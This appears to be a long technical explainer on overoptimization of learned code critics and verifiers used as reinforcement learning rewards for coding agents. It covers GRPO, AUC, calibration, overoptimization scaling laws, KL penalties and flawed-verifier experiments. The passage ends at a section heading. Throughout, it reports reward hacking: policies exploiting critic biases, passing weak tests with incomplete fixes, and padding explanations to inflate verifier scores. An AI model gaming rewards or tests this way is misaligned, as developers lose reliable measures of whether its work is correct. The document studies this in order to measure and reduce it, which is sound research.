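# Overoptimization of learned code critics used as reinforcement learning rewards

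## How a learned critic comes to reward a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to open files, run commands and edit code in a software repository, and then submits a change. Developers improve these agents with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scorer gives each attempt a number (the reward), and the model is updated to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For code, the scorer is usually a test suite. A learned critic is a second model that replaces the tests. It reads the attempt and estimates whether the change is correct without running it. Critics make mistakes, and an agent that trains against one for long enough may learn to write changes that score well but don't work. Overoptimization is the stage of training when the critic's score keeps rising while the real quality of the work falls.

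### One issue and its tests

*Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent's attempt to fix an issue in matplotlib, a Python plotting library. The issue concerned the colour of the offset text, the small multiplier such as 1e6 printed at the end of an axis. The agent submitted a patch, or diff, which is a set of line changes. The project's own fix introduced a helper variable. The agent's patch did the same job with an inline conditional, and it passed the tests. Yet a text-similarity measure gave the patch only 0.468 out of 1, and a learned critic, the DeepSWE Verifier, gave it 0.035. Training with that critic as the reward would probably have pushed the agent away from a correct fix.

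The tests for an issue like this come in two sets, following a pattern that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *SWE-bench*. They collected changes that maintainers had accepted and that both resolved a reported issue and touched the test files, then ran the tests before and after each fix. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the fix and pass after it, and every task has at least one. Pass-to-pass tests pass both times and check that a patch has not broken earlier behaviour; the median task has 51 of them. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the codebase has 438,000 lines, and the human fix adds or removes about 33 lines.

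A test-based reward turns those results into a number. In the version that *Li²SAO* (2026) documents, the scoring code starts a fresh container (an isolated machine image with the project's dependencies), resets the repository and applies the patch. It then restores the protected test files, undoing any edits the agent made to them, and runs the tests. The reward is 1 if all the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests pass, and 0 otherwise.

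A trajectory is the full record of an agent's attempt to produce a patch, including its messages, commands and tool outputs. A critic that scores whole trajectories has to process all of this text. The successful trajectories that Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected for *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* averaged about 19 turns and 19,000 tokens. Agents now take on much longer jobs. *SWE-Critix* (2026) cites a benchmark whose trajectories run from 53 to 532 turns and average millions of tokens.

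### Why developers want a critic

Tests need an environment in which the project installs and runs, and somebody has to build it. Pan and colleagues spent about 200 hours of human work and 10,000 CPU-core hours building environments for 2,438 tasks, fewer than 4 percent of the 64,689 they had extracted. The finished images take up 6 terabytes. *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports spending $891,000 on 45,320 environments, or roughly $20 each.

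Automation is lowering this cost. *SWE-Factory* (2025) reports an average of $0.045 per task, although its builder succeeded on only 269 of 671 issues. *EnvPilot* (2026) reaches a 75 percent success rate on its own benchmark. The argument from cost is therefore getting weaker for public projects. It holds up better for the private, enterprise and legacy code that Zeng and colleagues point to, which may have no reproducible environment and no usable test suite.

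Running the tests takes less work than building the environment they run in. *ExecuCritic* (2026) notes that a single sandbox call in repository repair may install dependencies and run many tests. But Zeng and colleagues timed their own training runs and found that the agent's attempts took 2,308 seconds on average, while scoring took between 41 and 180 seconds. The slowest scorer was their own critic, which searches the repository before giving a verdict.

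Even when tests exist, they can be wrong. Fu and colleagues show a task whose issue asks for a check of the full commit hash, but checking only the first seven characters is enough to pass the test. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) reports that some tests are too specific to one solution and some are unrelated to the issue.

Pass/fail rewards are also sparse. If every attempt at a hard issue fails, every attempt earns 0. A critic's continuous score can distinguish near misses from hopeless attempts. Tests can also give partial credit. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) adds two terms to the all-or-nothing reward, the share of failing tests that the patch fixes and the share of passing tests that it doesn't break. This helps less on the 60 percent of SWE-bench tasks that have only one fail-to-pass test, because the share fixed can only be 0 or 1.

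### From labelled attempts to a score

These critics are still trained on test results. Pan and colleagues ran agents on their tasks, labelled the attempts using the test results, and kept 1,318 successes and 1,318 failures. They then fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to read a trajectory and output one token, YES for a success or NO for a failure. Shum and colleagues use the same method with about 100,000 trajectories. Their prompt contains the whole interaction followed by the patch, and the critic judges whether the assistant resolved the request. Researchers train on repositories that have environments in the hope that the critics will also work on repositories that don't. The critics also learn from any attempts that the tests mislabelled.

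At scoring time the developers ignore which token the model would print and look at how probable it makes each one:

r = exp(l_yes) / (exp(l_yes) + exp(l_no))

Here l_yes and l_no are the log-probabilities of the two tokens. Suppose the model puts probability 0.60 on YES, 0.20 on NO and the rest on other tokens. The exponential undoes the logarithm, so r = 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. The score depends only on the gap between the two log-probabilities. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 2 in favour of YES gives 0.88, and a gap of 4 gives 0.98. The formula doesn't guarantee that three quarters of the attempts with a score of 0.75 are correct, so that has to be measured.

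In *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*, Wang (2025) trained a critic for OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, to predict a number at every step. The target is the final test result, 1 or 0, discounted by a factor of 0.99 for each step back from the end, so an action 50 steps before a success has a target of about 0.61. The Dockerless critic uses the two-token formula but has more information. It receives both the agent's patch and the reference patch (the fix the project adopted), and before scoring, it uses sub-agents to explore the repository and answer questions about the change.

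A reference patch also allows a reward with no learned part. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with such a reward. The reward is −1 for output in the wrong format and otherwise the output's similarity to the reference patch, scored from 0 to 1 by difflib, a text-comparison module in Python's standard library. The trained model solved 41.0 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset that people had checked by hand, as part of a pipeline that generated many patches and used tests to choose among them. When Wei and colleagues rewarded only exact matches, the average reward stayed near zero throughout training, which is another form of the sparsity problem.

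The similarity rule takes little compute and stays the same throughout training, but it compares text, which is only loosely related to how code behaves. The difflib ratio is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total length of both strings, so a 100-character patch with one fatal wrong character still scores 0.99, while the working matplotlib patch scored 0.468. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may keep the model from exploring equivalent fixes. A learned critic can in principle recognise an equivalent fix, as the Dockerless critic did when it gave the matplotlib patch 0.996, but nobody can work out its errors from a formula.

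### The training loop

The model in training is the policy. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method that both Wei and Zeng and their colleagues use, one round goes as follows. The policy makes several attempts, or rollouts, at the same issue; Wei and colleagues sampled 16. The scorer gives each a reward. The training code then computes a group-relative advantage for each attempt:

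A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update makes tokens more likely if they came from attempts with a positive advantage and less likely if they came from attempts with a negative one. A clipping rule limits the size of each step, and many recipes add a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of its starting model. The updated policy then generates the next round of attempts.

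For example, in a group of four patches, two of which work, the critic's scores might have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.255.

| Patch | Correct? | Critic's score | Advantage from critic | Advantage from tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 0.9 | +1.18 | −1 |
| B | yes | 0.8 | +0.78 | +1 |
| C | yes | 0.4 | −0.78 | +1 |
| D | no | 0.3 | −1.18 | −1 |

Training on the critic reinforces patch A most, although A is wrong, and discourages patch C, which works. Rewards from the tests would have reinforced both correct patches and discouraged both wrong ones. With the critic, the advantages of the two correct patches cancel out, so this group gives no net push towards correct code.

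Dividing by the standard deviation gives a group with close scores as much weight as one with widely spread scores. Scores of 0.52, 0.51, 0.47 and 0.46 would give the same advantages as those in the table, though the critic scores the patches almost equally. If all four patches were wrong, tests would score them all zero and the agent would learn nothing from the group. The critic would still rank them, and the update would reinforce the top one as strongly as if the scores were far apart. Dense scores make a critic attractive on hard issues, but they also let small score differences drive the update there, when the group has no correct attempt to compete.

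### AUC, calibration error and precision

AUC is the probability that the critic scores a random correct attempt above a random incorrect one. A perfect critic has an AUC of 1, and one that scores at random has an AUC of 0.5. The four patches above make four correct–incorrect pairs. The critic orders two of them correctly (B over D, C over D) and two incorrectly (A over B, A over C), so its AUC is 0.5.

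Zeng and colleagues tested four trained open-source critics on attempts at SWE-bench Verified and found AUCs from 0.486 to 0.667, while their own critic reached 0.810. These figures depend heavily on which agent's attempts the critic is scoring. The SWE-Gym critic got 0.610 in their test, but Shum and colleagues measured between 0.718 and 0.776 for it, depending on which agent produced the trajectories. Shum and colleagues' figures may also overstate how useful a critic is for training, because they pool attempts at all 500 issues, and a critic can do well on a pool by recognising which issues are easy. That doesn't help within a training group, where every attempt is at the same issue.

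Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the critic's confidence and the observed share of correct attempts. To compute it, researchers sort attempts into bins by score, take the gap in each bin, and average the gaps weighted by bin size. Say a critic scores 50 attempts at 0.9, and 30 of them (60 percent) are correct. It scores another 50 at 0.2, and 10 (20 percent) are correct. The gaps are 0.3 and 0, so the ECE is 0.15. AUC does not detect miscalibration of this kind because it depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. Group-relative advantages also remove some miscalibration. If the critic scores every attempt in a group too high by the same amount, subtracting the group mean removes the excess, but differences in error between attempts remain.

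Precision is the share of accepted attempts that are correct, where an attempt is accepted if it scores above a threshold set by the developer. With a threshold of 0.5, the critic accepts patches A and B. Patch A is a false positive, a wrong patch that the critic accepts as correct, so the critic's precision is 0.5. *ARE* (2025) reports a measurement from assistant tasks rather than code patches. On 450 attempts labelled by people, a language model prompted to act as judge accepted 83 percent of the successful ones, but its precision was 0.53, so nearly half of the attempts it accepted had failed.

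A critic's precision falls as tasks get harder, even if the critic stays the same. If it accepts 80 percent of correct patches and 10 percent of wrong ones, its precision is 0.89 when half of the agent's patches are correct and 0.47 when only a tenth are.

### What counts as overoptimization

During training, the policy learns to raise the critic's score, which is called the proxy score. The true score is the quality that the proxy stands for, and researchers measure it with tests or an exact checker that plays no part in the reward. It would be overoptimization if the average critic score rose from 0.70 to 0.85 between two checkpoints while the pass rate on held-out tests fell from 40 to 33 percent. A researcher who plotted only the critic's score would see steady progress. If both scores fall, something else has gone wrong, such as an unstable update.

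Random error in a critic's scores doesn't necessarily lead to overoptimization. It pushes the policy in different directions from one group to the next, which mostly slows learning. Zeng and colleagues reduce this noise by averaging several independent evaluations of each patch. Averaging doesn't remove an error that recurs in every evaluation, such as a bonus for patches that come with a confident explanation, and a policy can learn to exploit that kind of error.

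Reward hacking is a broader term than overoptimization and covers any behaviour that earns reward through a flaw in the scorer instead of by doing the task. An agent may do this in a few attempts while its true score is still rising, so hacking can occur without overoptimization. Gaming the tests is a form of reward hacking that exploits a flaw in the test suite and involves no critic. For example, in the task that Fu and colleagues describe, a patch that compares only seven characters of the commit hash would earn full marks. Such cases still affect measurement because tests that accept wrong patches also inflate the measured true score.

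### Why training presses harder than selection

Before developers used critics as rewards, they used them mainly for best-of-n selection, in which the agent makes n attempts and the one the critic scores highest becomes the answer. Pan and colleagues used this method to raise their agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 20.6 percent with one attempt to 29.8 percent with eight and 32.0 percent with sixteen. At least one attempt was correct on 37.8 percent of tasks with eight attempts and 42.8 percent with sixteen. The share of tasks on which the critic chose a wrong patch when a correct one was available therefore grew from 8.0 to 10.8 percent. Additional attempts produce more correct patches, but also more wrong ones that the critic may overrate.

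Selection, however, only chooses among attempts the policy already makes, while training changes which attempts it makes. Suppose one attempt in a thousand shows some habit that the critic overrates. The habit will appear among the candidates for best-of-16 selection on about 1.6 percent of issues, and a bad pick on one issue does not make the next more likely. Wei and colleagues trained on 512 attempts per step for 1,600 steps. In a run of that size, the habit would appear about once every two steps at the start, and each time an attempt with the habit scored highest in its group, the update would make the habit a little more common.

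Meanwhile, the critic has to score attempts that are less and less like the ones it learned from. Pan and colleagues found that this matters even when the agent isn't being trained. When a critic trained only on trajectories from Claude and GPT models selected among their own agent's attempts, the success rate levelled off at around 22 percent. With a critic that had also seen that agent's trajectories, it reached 27 percent with eight attempts. In reinforcement learning, every update moves the policy further from the critic's training data and towards whatever the critic scores highly. Once every attempt in a group shares the overrated habit, the bonus cancels out of the advantages, and nothing in the critic's scores pulls the policy back.

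## The rise and fall of true quality, and what a KL penalty changes

Researchers first measured overoptimization carefully on text answers, not on code. Following the true score through whole runs would have taken an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the truth. They had the gold model label the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and used 90,000 of these labels to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models from the GPT-3 family against each proxy, by best-of-n selection or by reinforcement learning, and plotted both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

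One of the prompts Gao and colleagues used is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With ten answers to choose from, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With a hundred, it picked an answer about a tornado. The proxy's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, and the gold score dropped to −0.34. With 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. Results on single prompts are this erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts. The pothole's high score also shows that the gold model is fallible. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't capture the gap between the gold labels and what people want.

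### Distance from the starting model

To compare runs, Gao and colleagues needed a measure of how much optimization a policy had undergone. They used KL divergence:

KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The sum runs over all possible outputs y. π(y) is the probability of an output under the optimized policy, and π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Suppose a model's rate of correct patches rises from 40 to 80 percent. If we count patches only as correct or wrong, the divergence is 0.8 × log 2 + 0.2 × log(1/3), or about 0.33 nats.

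For best-of-n selection there is a formula that needs no measurement, KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. Sixteen attempts give 1.8 nats, a thousand give 5.9, and 60,000 give 10. Because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, Gao and colleagues worked with its square root, d = √KL. They found that two short formulas fit the gold score R, measured relative to the starting model:

Best-of-n selection: R = d(a − b d)

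Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The constant a describes the early gain, and b describes the loss that builds up later. Both depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 attempts. They then extended the experiment to 60,000 attempts to test the formula, and it predicted the new results well. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably doesn't describe the very beginning of a run.

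The gold score peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, R = a d − b d², so the slope is a − 2b d and the peak is at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning, R = a d − b d log d. The slope is a − b log d − b, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1).

With the invented constants a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold score under reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(1.5), or about 4.5, which is a KL divergence of about 20 nats. The peak score is b × d, or about 1.8. The score falls back to its starting value at d = exp(2.5), or about 12.2, and a policy trained beyond that point is worse than it was before training. The fall is slower than the rise, taking 1.7 times the distance in d.

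These distances don't allow a fair comparison between selection and training. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and also for the same amount of overoptimization. A policy can increase its divergence by changing its wording in ways that affect neither the gold score nor the proxy score. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a slightly different and higher peak. Within one method, d is still a useful measure of how far optimization has gone. In their reinforcement learning runs without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

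### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave higher peaks. In the reinforcement learning fits, the coefficient a barely changed with proxy size, so Gao and colleagues held it constant and attributed the whole difference to b, which fell smoothly as the proxies grew. Because b sits inside an exponential, a small reduction has a large effect. In the invented example, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.36 moves the peak from 20 nats to 35 and raises its height from 1.8 to 2.1.

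More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training a proxy on the same comparisons four times did not change the gold score, but training it on four times as many distinct comparisons improved the score substantially.

A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a better gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is weak evidence against the concern that stronger agents will exploit a critic sooner. However, the comparison covers only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

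Random noise would flatten the gold curve but couldn't make it turn down. If the proxy score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true score, each extra point of proxy score would still add half a point of true score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the downturn to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy may learn to reward length and keep rewarding it after answers have become far too long.

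They found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. They repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. About a third of the prompts concerned coding, but the gold model judged those answers too, and not a test suite. According to their law, the achievable gain grows roughly as

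√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the most divergence the developer allows. The law combines two ceilings. A policy that stays within K nats of its starting model can improve by at most σ√(2K), where σ is the spread in true quality among answers. The data set the other ceiling. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so they can't direct a policy to anything better than the best of those, and the best of m draws from a bell curve improves only as √(2 log m).

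The law implies that a developer should raise the KL budget with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify roughly 2.3 more nats. It also implies that returns diminish steeply, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √log M by only 1.4.

The formula fits closely, but for the smallest proxy, plain log M fits almost as well. It accounted for 99.0 percent of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 99.2 percent for √log M. The square root fits better for the larger proxies. A bigger limitation is that Aouad and colleagues trained no policies. They selected or reweighted answers that the starting model had already written, up to 8,192 for each prompt, which corresponds to about 8 nats for best-of-n. Their mathematics also gives a ceiling on the gain, which explains why more optimization stops helping but not how far quality then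 falls.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

If quality falls as the policy moves away from its starting model, developers can penalize the policy for moving. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a KL penalty as the most popular safeguard of this kind in training with learned reward models as of 2026. Training then maximizes the policy's average score minus β times its KL divergence from the starting model, where the developer chooses β.

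The best possible policy under this rule has a simple form. Let r(y) be the critic's score for patch y. The quantity to maximize is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

and the probabilities π(y) must add up to 1. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one patch to another can't improve the total, so the derivative with respect to π(y) must be the same for every patch:

r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) − β = constant

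Solving this for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y) / β)

The best policy takes each patch's starting probability, multiplies it by an exponential of the critic's score, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. A large β keeps the policy close to where it started, while as β approaches zero, all the probability goes to the patches the critic scores highest.

In an invented example, a starting model writes correct patches 40 percent of the time, plainly wrong ones 59 percent, and convincing but wrong ones 1 percent. The critic scores them 0.8, 0.2 and 0.99, respectively.

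| β | Correct | Plainly wrong | Convincing but wrong | Average critic score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40% | 59% | 1% | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 68% | 30% | 2% | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| 0.15 | 90% | 2% | 8% | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 85% | 0.3% | 14% | 0.83 | 1.01 |
| 0.05 | 47% | <0.1% | 53% | 0.90 | 2.17 |
| 0.02 | 0.3% | <0.1% | 99.7% | 0.99 | 4.57 |

At first, weakening the penalty mostly removes plainly wrong patches, and the share of correct ones more than doubles. By β = 0.15 few plainly wrong patches remain, and further gains in score have to come from replacing correct patches with convincing but wrong ones. Correct patches initially outnumber convincing ones 40 to 1, but the formula multiplies the ratio of convincing to correct patches by exp(0.19/β), where 0.19 is the difference in their scores. That factor is 7 at β = 0.1, 45 at β = 0.05 and over 13,000 at β = 0.02.

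This critic's AUC, the usual measure, is an excellent 0.98, compared with 0.81 for the Dockerless critic. That means it scores a correct patch above 59 of every 60 wrong ones. But convincing wrong patches are so rare among the starting model's patches that they barely affect the AUC. They hurt best-of-n selection more as n grows. With this critic, best-of-16 would return a correct patch about 85 percent of the time, and best-of-100 only about 37 percent.

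The values of β in the table don't carry over directly to real runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, describes the usual implementation. For each token, the training code subtracts the log-probability under the starting model from the log-probability under the current policy and multiplies the difference by β to get a penalty. A token that has become twice as likely lowers the reward by 0.69β. The critic usually gives only one score, at the end, but the penalties apply to every token, so their sum can be large over a trajectory of 19,000 tokens. If the code averages the penalties over tokens instead of summing them, the same β makes the total penalty 19,000 times weaker.

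Group-relative advantages again change the scale of the critic's scores relative to the KL penalty. When the code divides the scores by the group's standard deviation but not the penalty, a standard deviation of 0.02 has roughly the same effect as making β fifty times smaller. The penalty is therefore relatively weakest on the issues where the critic's scores are closest together.

### Penalizing the run or stopping it early

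Gao and colleagues tested the penalty in their text experiment, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. They found that runs with a stronger penalty settled at a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy, but had the same gold score at any given divergence as a run without a penalty. They concluded that the effect was like early stopping, in which the developer ends the run at an earlier checkpoint. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, so the gap between the two widened. Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of all their other experiments. They caution that the result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

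A simplified calculation shows why stopping training early might be equivalent to adding a KL penalty. Suppose each training step, with no penalty, multiplies the probability of every patch y by exp(h × r(y)) and rescales, where r(y) is the patch's score and h is a small step size. After k steps, the probability of a patch is proportional to π₀(y) exp(hk × r(y)). This is exactly the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 1/(hk), so stopping sooner is the same as penalizing more. Real updates change shared network weights instead of adjusting each patch's probability separately, so the match will not be exact.

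If the equivalence holds, early stopping usually takes less compute, because one run produces many checkpoints, while each value of β needs a separate run. With either method, the developer needs true scores, from tests on at least some of the tasks, to find the peak. The average critic score rises in every row of the table, so it can't be used to identify the best policy, which is near β = 0.15. A penalty chosen without true scores still keeps an unattended run from drifting indefinitely, but the policy may settle well before or well past the peak.

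### Heavy-tailed errors

The patches in the example have scores between 0 and 1, but a KL penalty may fail more completely when a proxy's errors can be arbitrarily large. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) named this failure after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. They write the proxy score as the true score plus an error and examine how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. In a heavy-tailed distribution, this probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

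If the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, the starting model makes an error above 1,000 once in a billion attempts. A policy that does so once in a thousand attempts adds at least 1 to its average proxy score, with a KL divergence of only about 0.013 nats. Making errors above a million once in a million attempts adds at least as much, with a divergence of about 0.00003 nats. By using ever larger and rarer errors, a policy can reach any average proxy score with almost no KL divergence. It behaves as before on nearly every attempt, so its true score stays about the same. If the chance of an error above t were exp(−t), making errors above 1,000 once in a thousand attempts would require about 0.99 nats, and using larger, rarer errors would not reduce that.

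Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. To learn what the errors of real reward models look like, they took two open models for text, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, scored tens of thousands of random or model-written sequences, and searched for inputs with extreme scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. The highest-scoring input they found was so improbable that using it in 1 percent of answers would require a KL divergence of 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They could not search all possible inputs, so rarer extremes may exist.

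The catastrophic version is mostly a remote risk with the critics in this field. Shum and colleagues use YES/NO scores between 0 and 1, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe. Group-relative advantages are limited too, because dividing by the standard deviation in a group of 16 attempts keeps every advantage below about 3.9, whatever the critic's scores. A reward model with unbounded scores and no such normalization would be more exposed.

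But the policy in the patch example failed even with bounded scores, because its critic violates the other condition, independence. The critic's largest overestimates all fall on wrong patches. Kwa and colleagues explain the curves of Gao and colleagues the same way. Because the reward models they tested looked light-tailed, they suspect that the errors depended on true quality and that the answers with the largest errors tended to be bad. They give a small example in which even a proxy that is right on average at every level of quality fails, because it is noisy for middling answers and exact for very good and very bad ones. The highest scores go to middling answers that the noise overrates, so selecting hard enough on the score brings average quality back to where it started.

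*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) answers the heavy-tail argument by replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, a related measure that can give a larger penalty for making a rare output much more common. The paper proves that, for a broad class of error distributions, the proxy score can't grow without bound while this divergence stays under a fixed limit. Outputs with high scores can still be bad, however, as they can when the scores are bounded from the start.

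### Code runs with and without a penalty

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) varied the KL penalty in reinforcement learning on code. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on short programming problems and tracked its accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that checks programs with tests. The reward was the model's own certainty rather than a learned critic's score. They computed certainty in four ways from how sharply the model's probabilities concentrated on a few tokens. Certainty is still a proxy for correctness, and a model can raise it without writing better programs. The table gives peak and final accuracy with no penalty and with a coefficient of 0.005.

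| Certainty measure | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.2% → 9.3% | 15.0% → 13.0% |
| Token entropy | 16.6% → 13.9% | 16.0% → 12.7% |
| Trajectory entropy | 15.1% → 13.9% | 15.3% → 14.2% |
| Probability disparity | 15.0% → 13.3% | 15.9% → 14.1% |

The first row makes the penalty look better than it was. The 9.3 percent comes from step 200 and the 13.0 percent from step 80, so part of the difference may reflect a shorter run. Output length allows a closer comparison. Without a penalty, the self-certainty model's answers shrank from about 7,350 tokens to under 1,000 by step 90, and with the penalty they were down to about 1,460 by step 80, which suggests a modest delay. All four penalized runs still ended below their peaks, and for token entropy the final accuracy was lower with the penalty than without. Jin and colleagues repeated the comparison on a 7-billion-parameter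 coding model and found that the penalty also slowed the collapse there without preventing it.

When Jin and colleagues used tests as the reward, the small model ended at 15.4 percent and did not collapse, even without a KL penalty. The quality of the reward made more difference than the penalty. It is uncertain how far this carries over to a learned critic, because a critic's scoring rule stays fixed unless somebody retrains it, whereas the certainty reward changes with every update to the model. The formula for the best penalized policy therefore doesn't apply to the certainty reward.

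A KL penalty can also hold back useful learning. *Kevin* (2025) describes a model trained to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. After the model produced nonsensical and repetitive outputs, its developers tried a KL coefficient of 0.001 to stabilize training. The reward levelled off, while the run without a penalty kept improving. They dropped the penalty and instead stabilized training by clipping the gradient, which limits the size of each update. Because their problem was instability rather than a flawed critic, the experiment shows a drawback of the penalty but doesn't test its main benefit.

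*Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (2025) combines a learned reward model with a KL penalty to train a model that writes code review comments rather than patches. The reward is the reward model's score minus the penalty. The paper's justification for the penalty, that without it the model might write meaningless text that scores well, is an expectation rather than a measured result.

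The best-known reinforcement learning runs on repository tasks don't test whether a KL penalty helps. *SWE-RM* (Shum and colleagues) compares several kinds of feedback, but the reward it defines contains no KL term, and it doesn't compare penalty strengths. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant of GRPO with clipped updates, a different baseline for the advantages and a correction for length, but mentions no KL term. Testing the penalty on repository patches would mean training one agent against one fixed critic at several values of β and running held-out tests at every checkpoint. Comparing those results with the checkpoints of an unpenalized run would show whether the penalty does anything for a coding agent that early stopping doesn't.

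## Training against flawed verifiers while an exact one keeps score

Two experiments from late 2026 trained models against flawed verifiers (programs or models that score outputs) and measured the true score throughout. The tasks were simple enough for a program to grade every output exactly, whereas the gold model that Gao and colleagues used could itself be wrong. The researchers deliberately built flaws into nearly all of these verifiers, and none of the verifiers is a learned critic that reads patches. The experiments therefore show how training exploits a flaw, but not which flaws a patch critic has.

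### Explaining access decisions

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to explain why an access-control program, which they call a policy gate, allowed or blocked an AI agent's tool call. A gate is an ordered list of rules about ten features of the call, such as the tool, the user's role and the target domain. The features can combine in only 124,416 ways, so a computer can check them all. The model reads the call, the rules and the decision, and writes an explanation of two to four sentences.

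The exact verifier finds every minimal sufficient reason for the decision. This is a set of features that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, and that contains nothing superfluous. The verifier then scores the features that the explanation cites:

precision = cited features that belong to a minimal reason / all cited features

recall = the largest share of any one minimal reason that the explanation cites

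true score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Overlong explanations and wrong decisions lose points. An explanation that cites eight features, of which three matter, has a precision of 0.375, so even with perfect recall it scores only 0.55.

Every run started from the same fine-tuned model, which had a true score of 0.731, and lasted 150 steps. The exact verifier scored every rollout in all runs. A degraded verifier supplied the reward, except in the control runs, where the exact verifier did. The table gives final true scores on 96 decisions from four gates not in the training set. Two scores separated by a comma come from two random seeds.

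| Verifier supplying the reward | Its flaw | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact (control) | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Checks that the cited features guarantee the decision, but ignores superfluous ones | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | Leaves out precision | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | Checks only the decision word | 0.714 |
| Extraction noise, 5% | Randomly flips whether each feature counts as cited | 0.821 |
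| Extraction noise, 15% | Same | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Extraction noise, 30% | Same | 0.641 |
| Coarse taxonomy | Can't tell related features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Stale policy | Lacks one of the gate's rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | A model decides which features the text cites | 0.865 |

The model exploited the sufficiency and recall-only verifiers by padding its explanations with extra features. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one sufficiency run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. On the held-out gates, the first sufficiency run ended with a proxy score of 0.940 and a true score of 0.667, and the recall-only run ended with a proxy score of 0.974 and a true score of 0.692. The explanations became shorter in all three runs, so a developer watching for longer answers would have missed the padding.

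The outcome-only verifier did harm in a different way, by giving the model nothing to learn from on 137 of the 150 steps. Nearly every explanation contained the right decision word, so all the attempts in a group usually earned the same reward and their advantages were zero.

Heavy noise lowered the true score about as much as the exploited verifiers did. Because each explanation has ten features, a 15 percent flip rate corrupts the scoring of about 80 percent of explanations. But the noisy verifiers scored the explanations below their true quality, whereas the sufficiency verifier gave them nearly perfect scores.

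### Ranking errors and optimism

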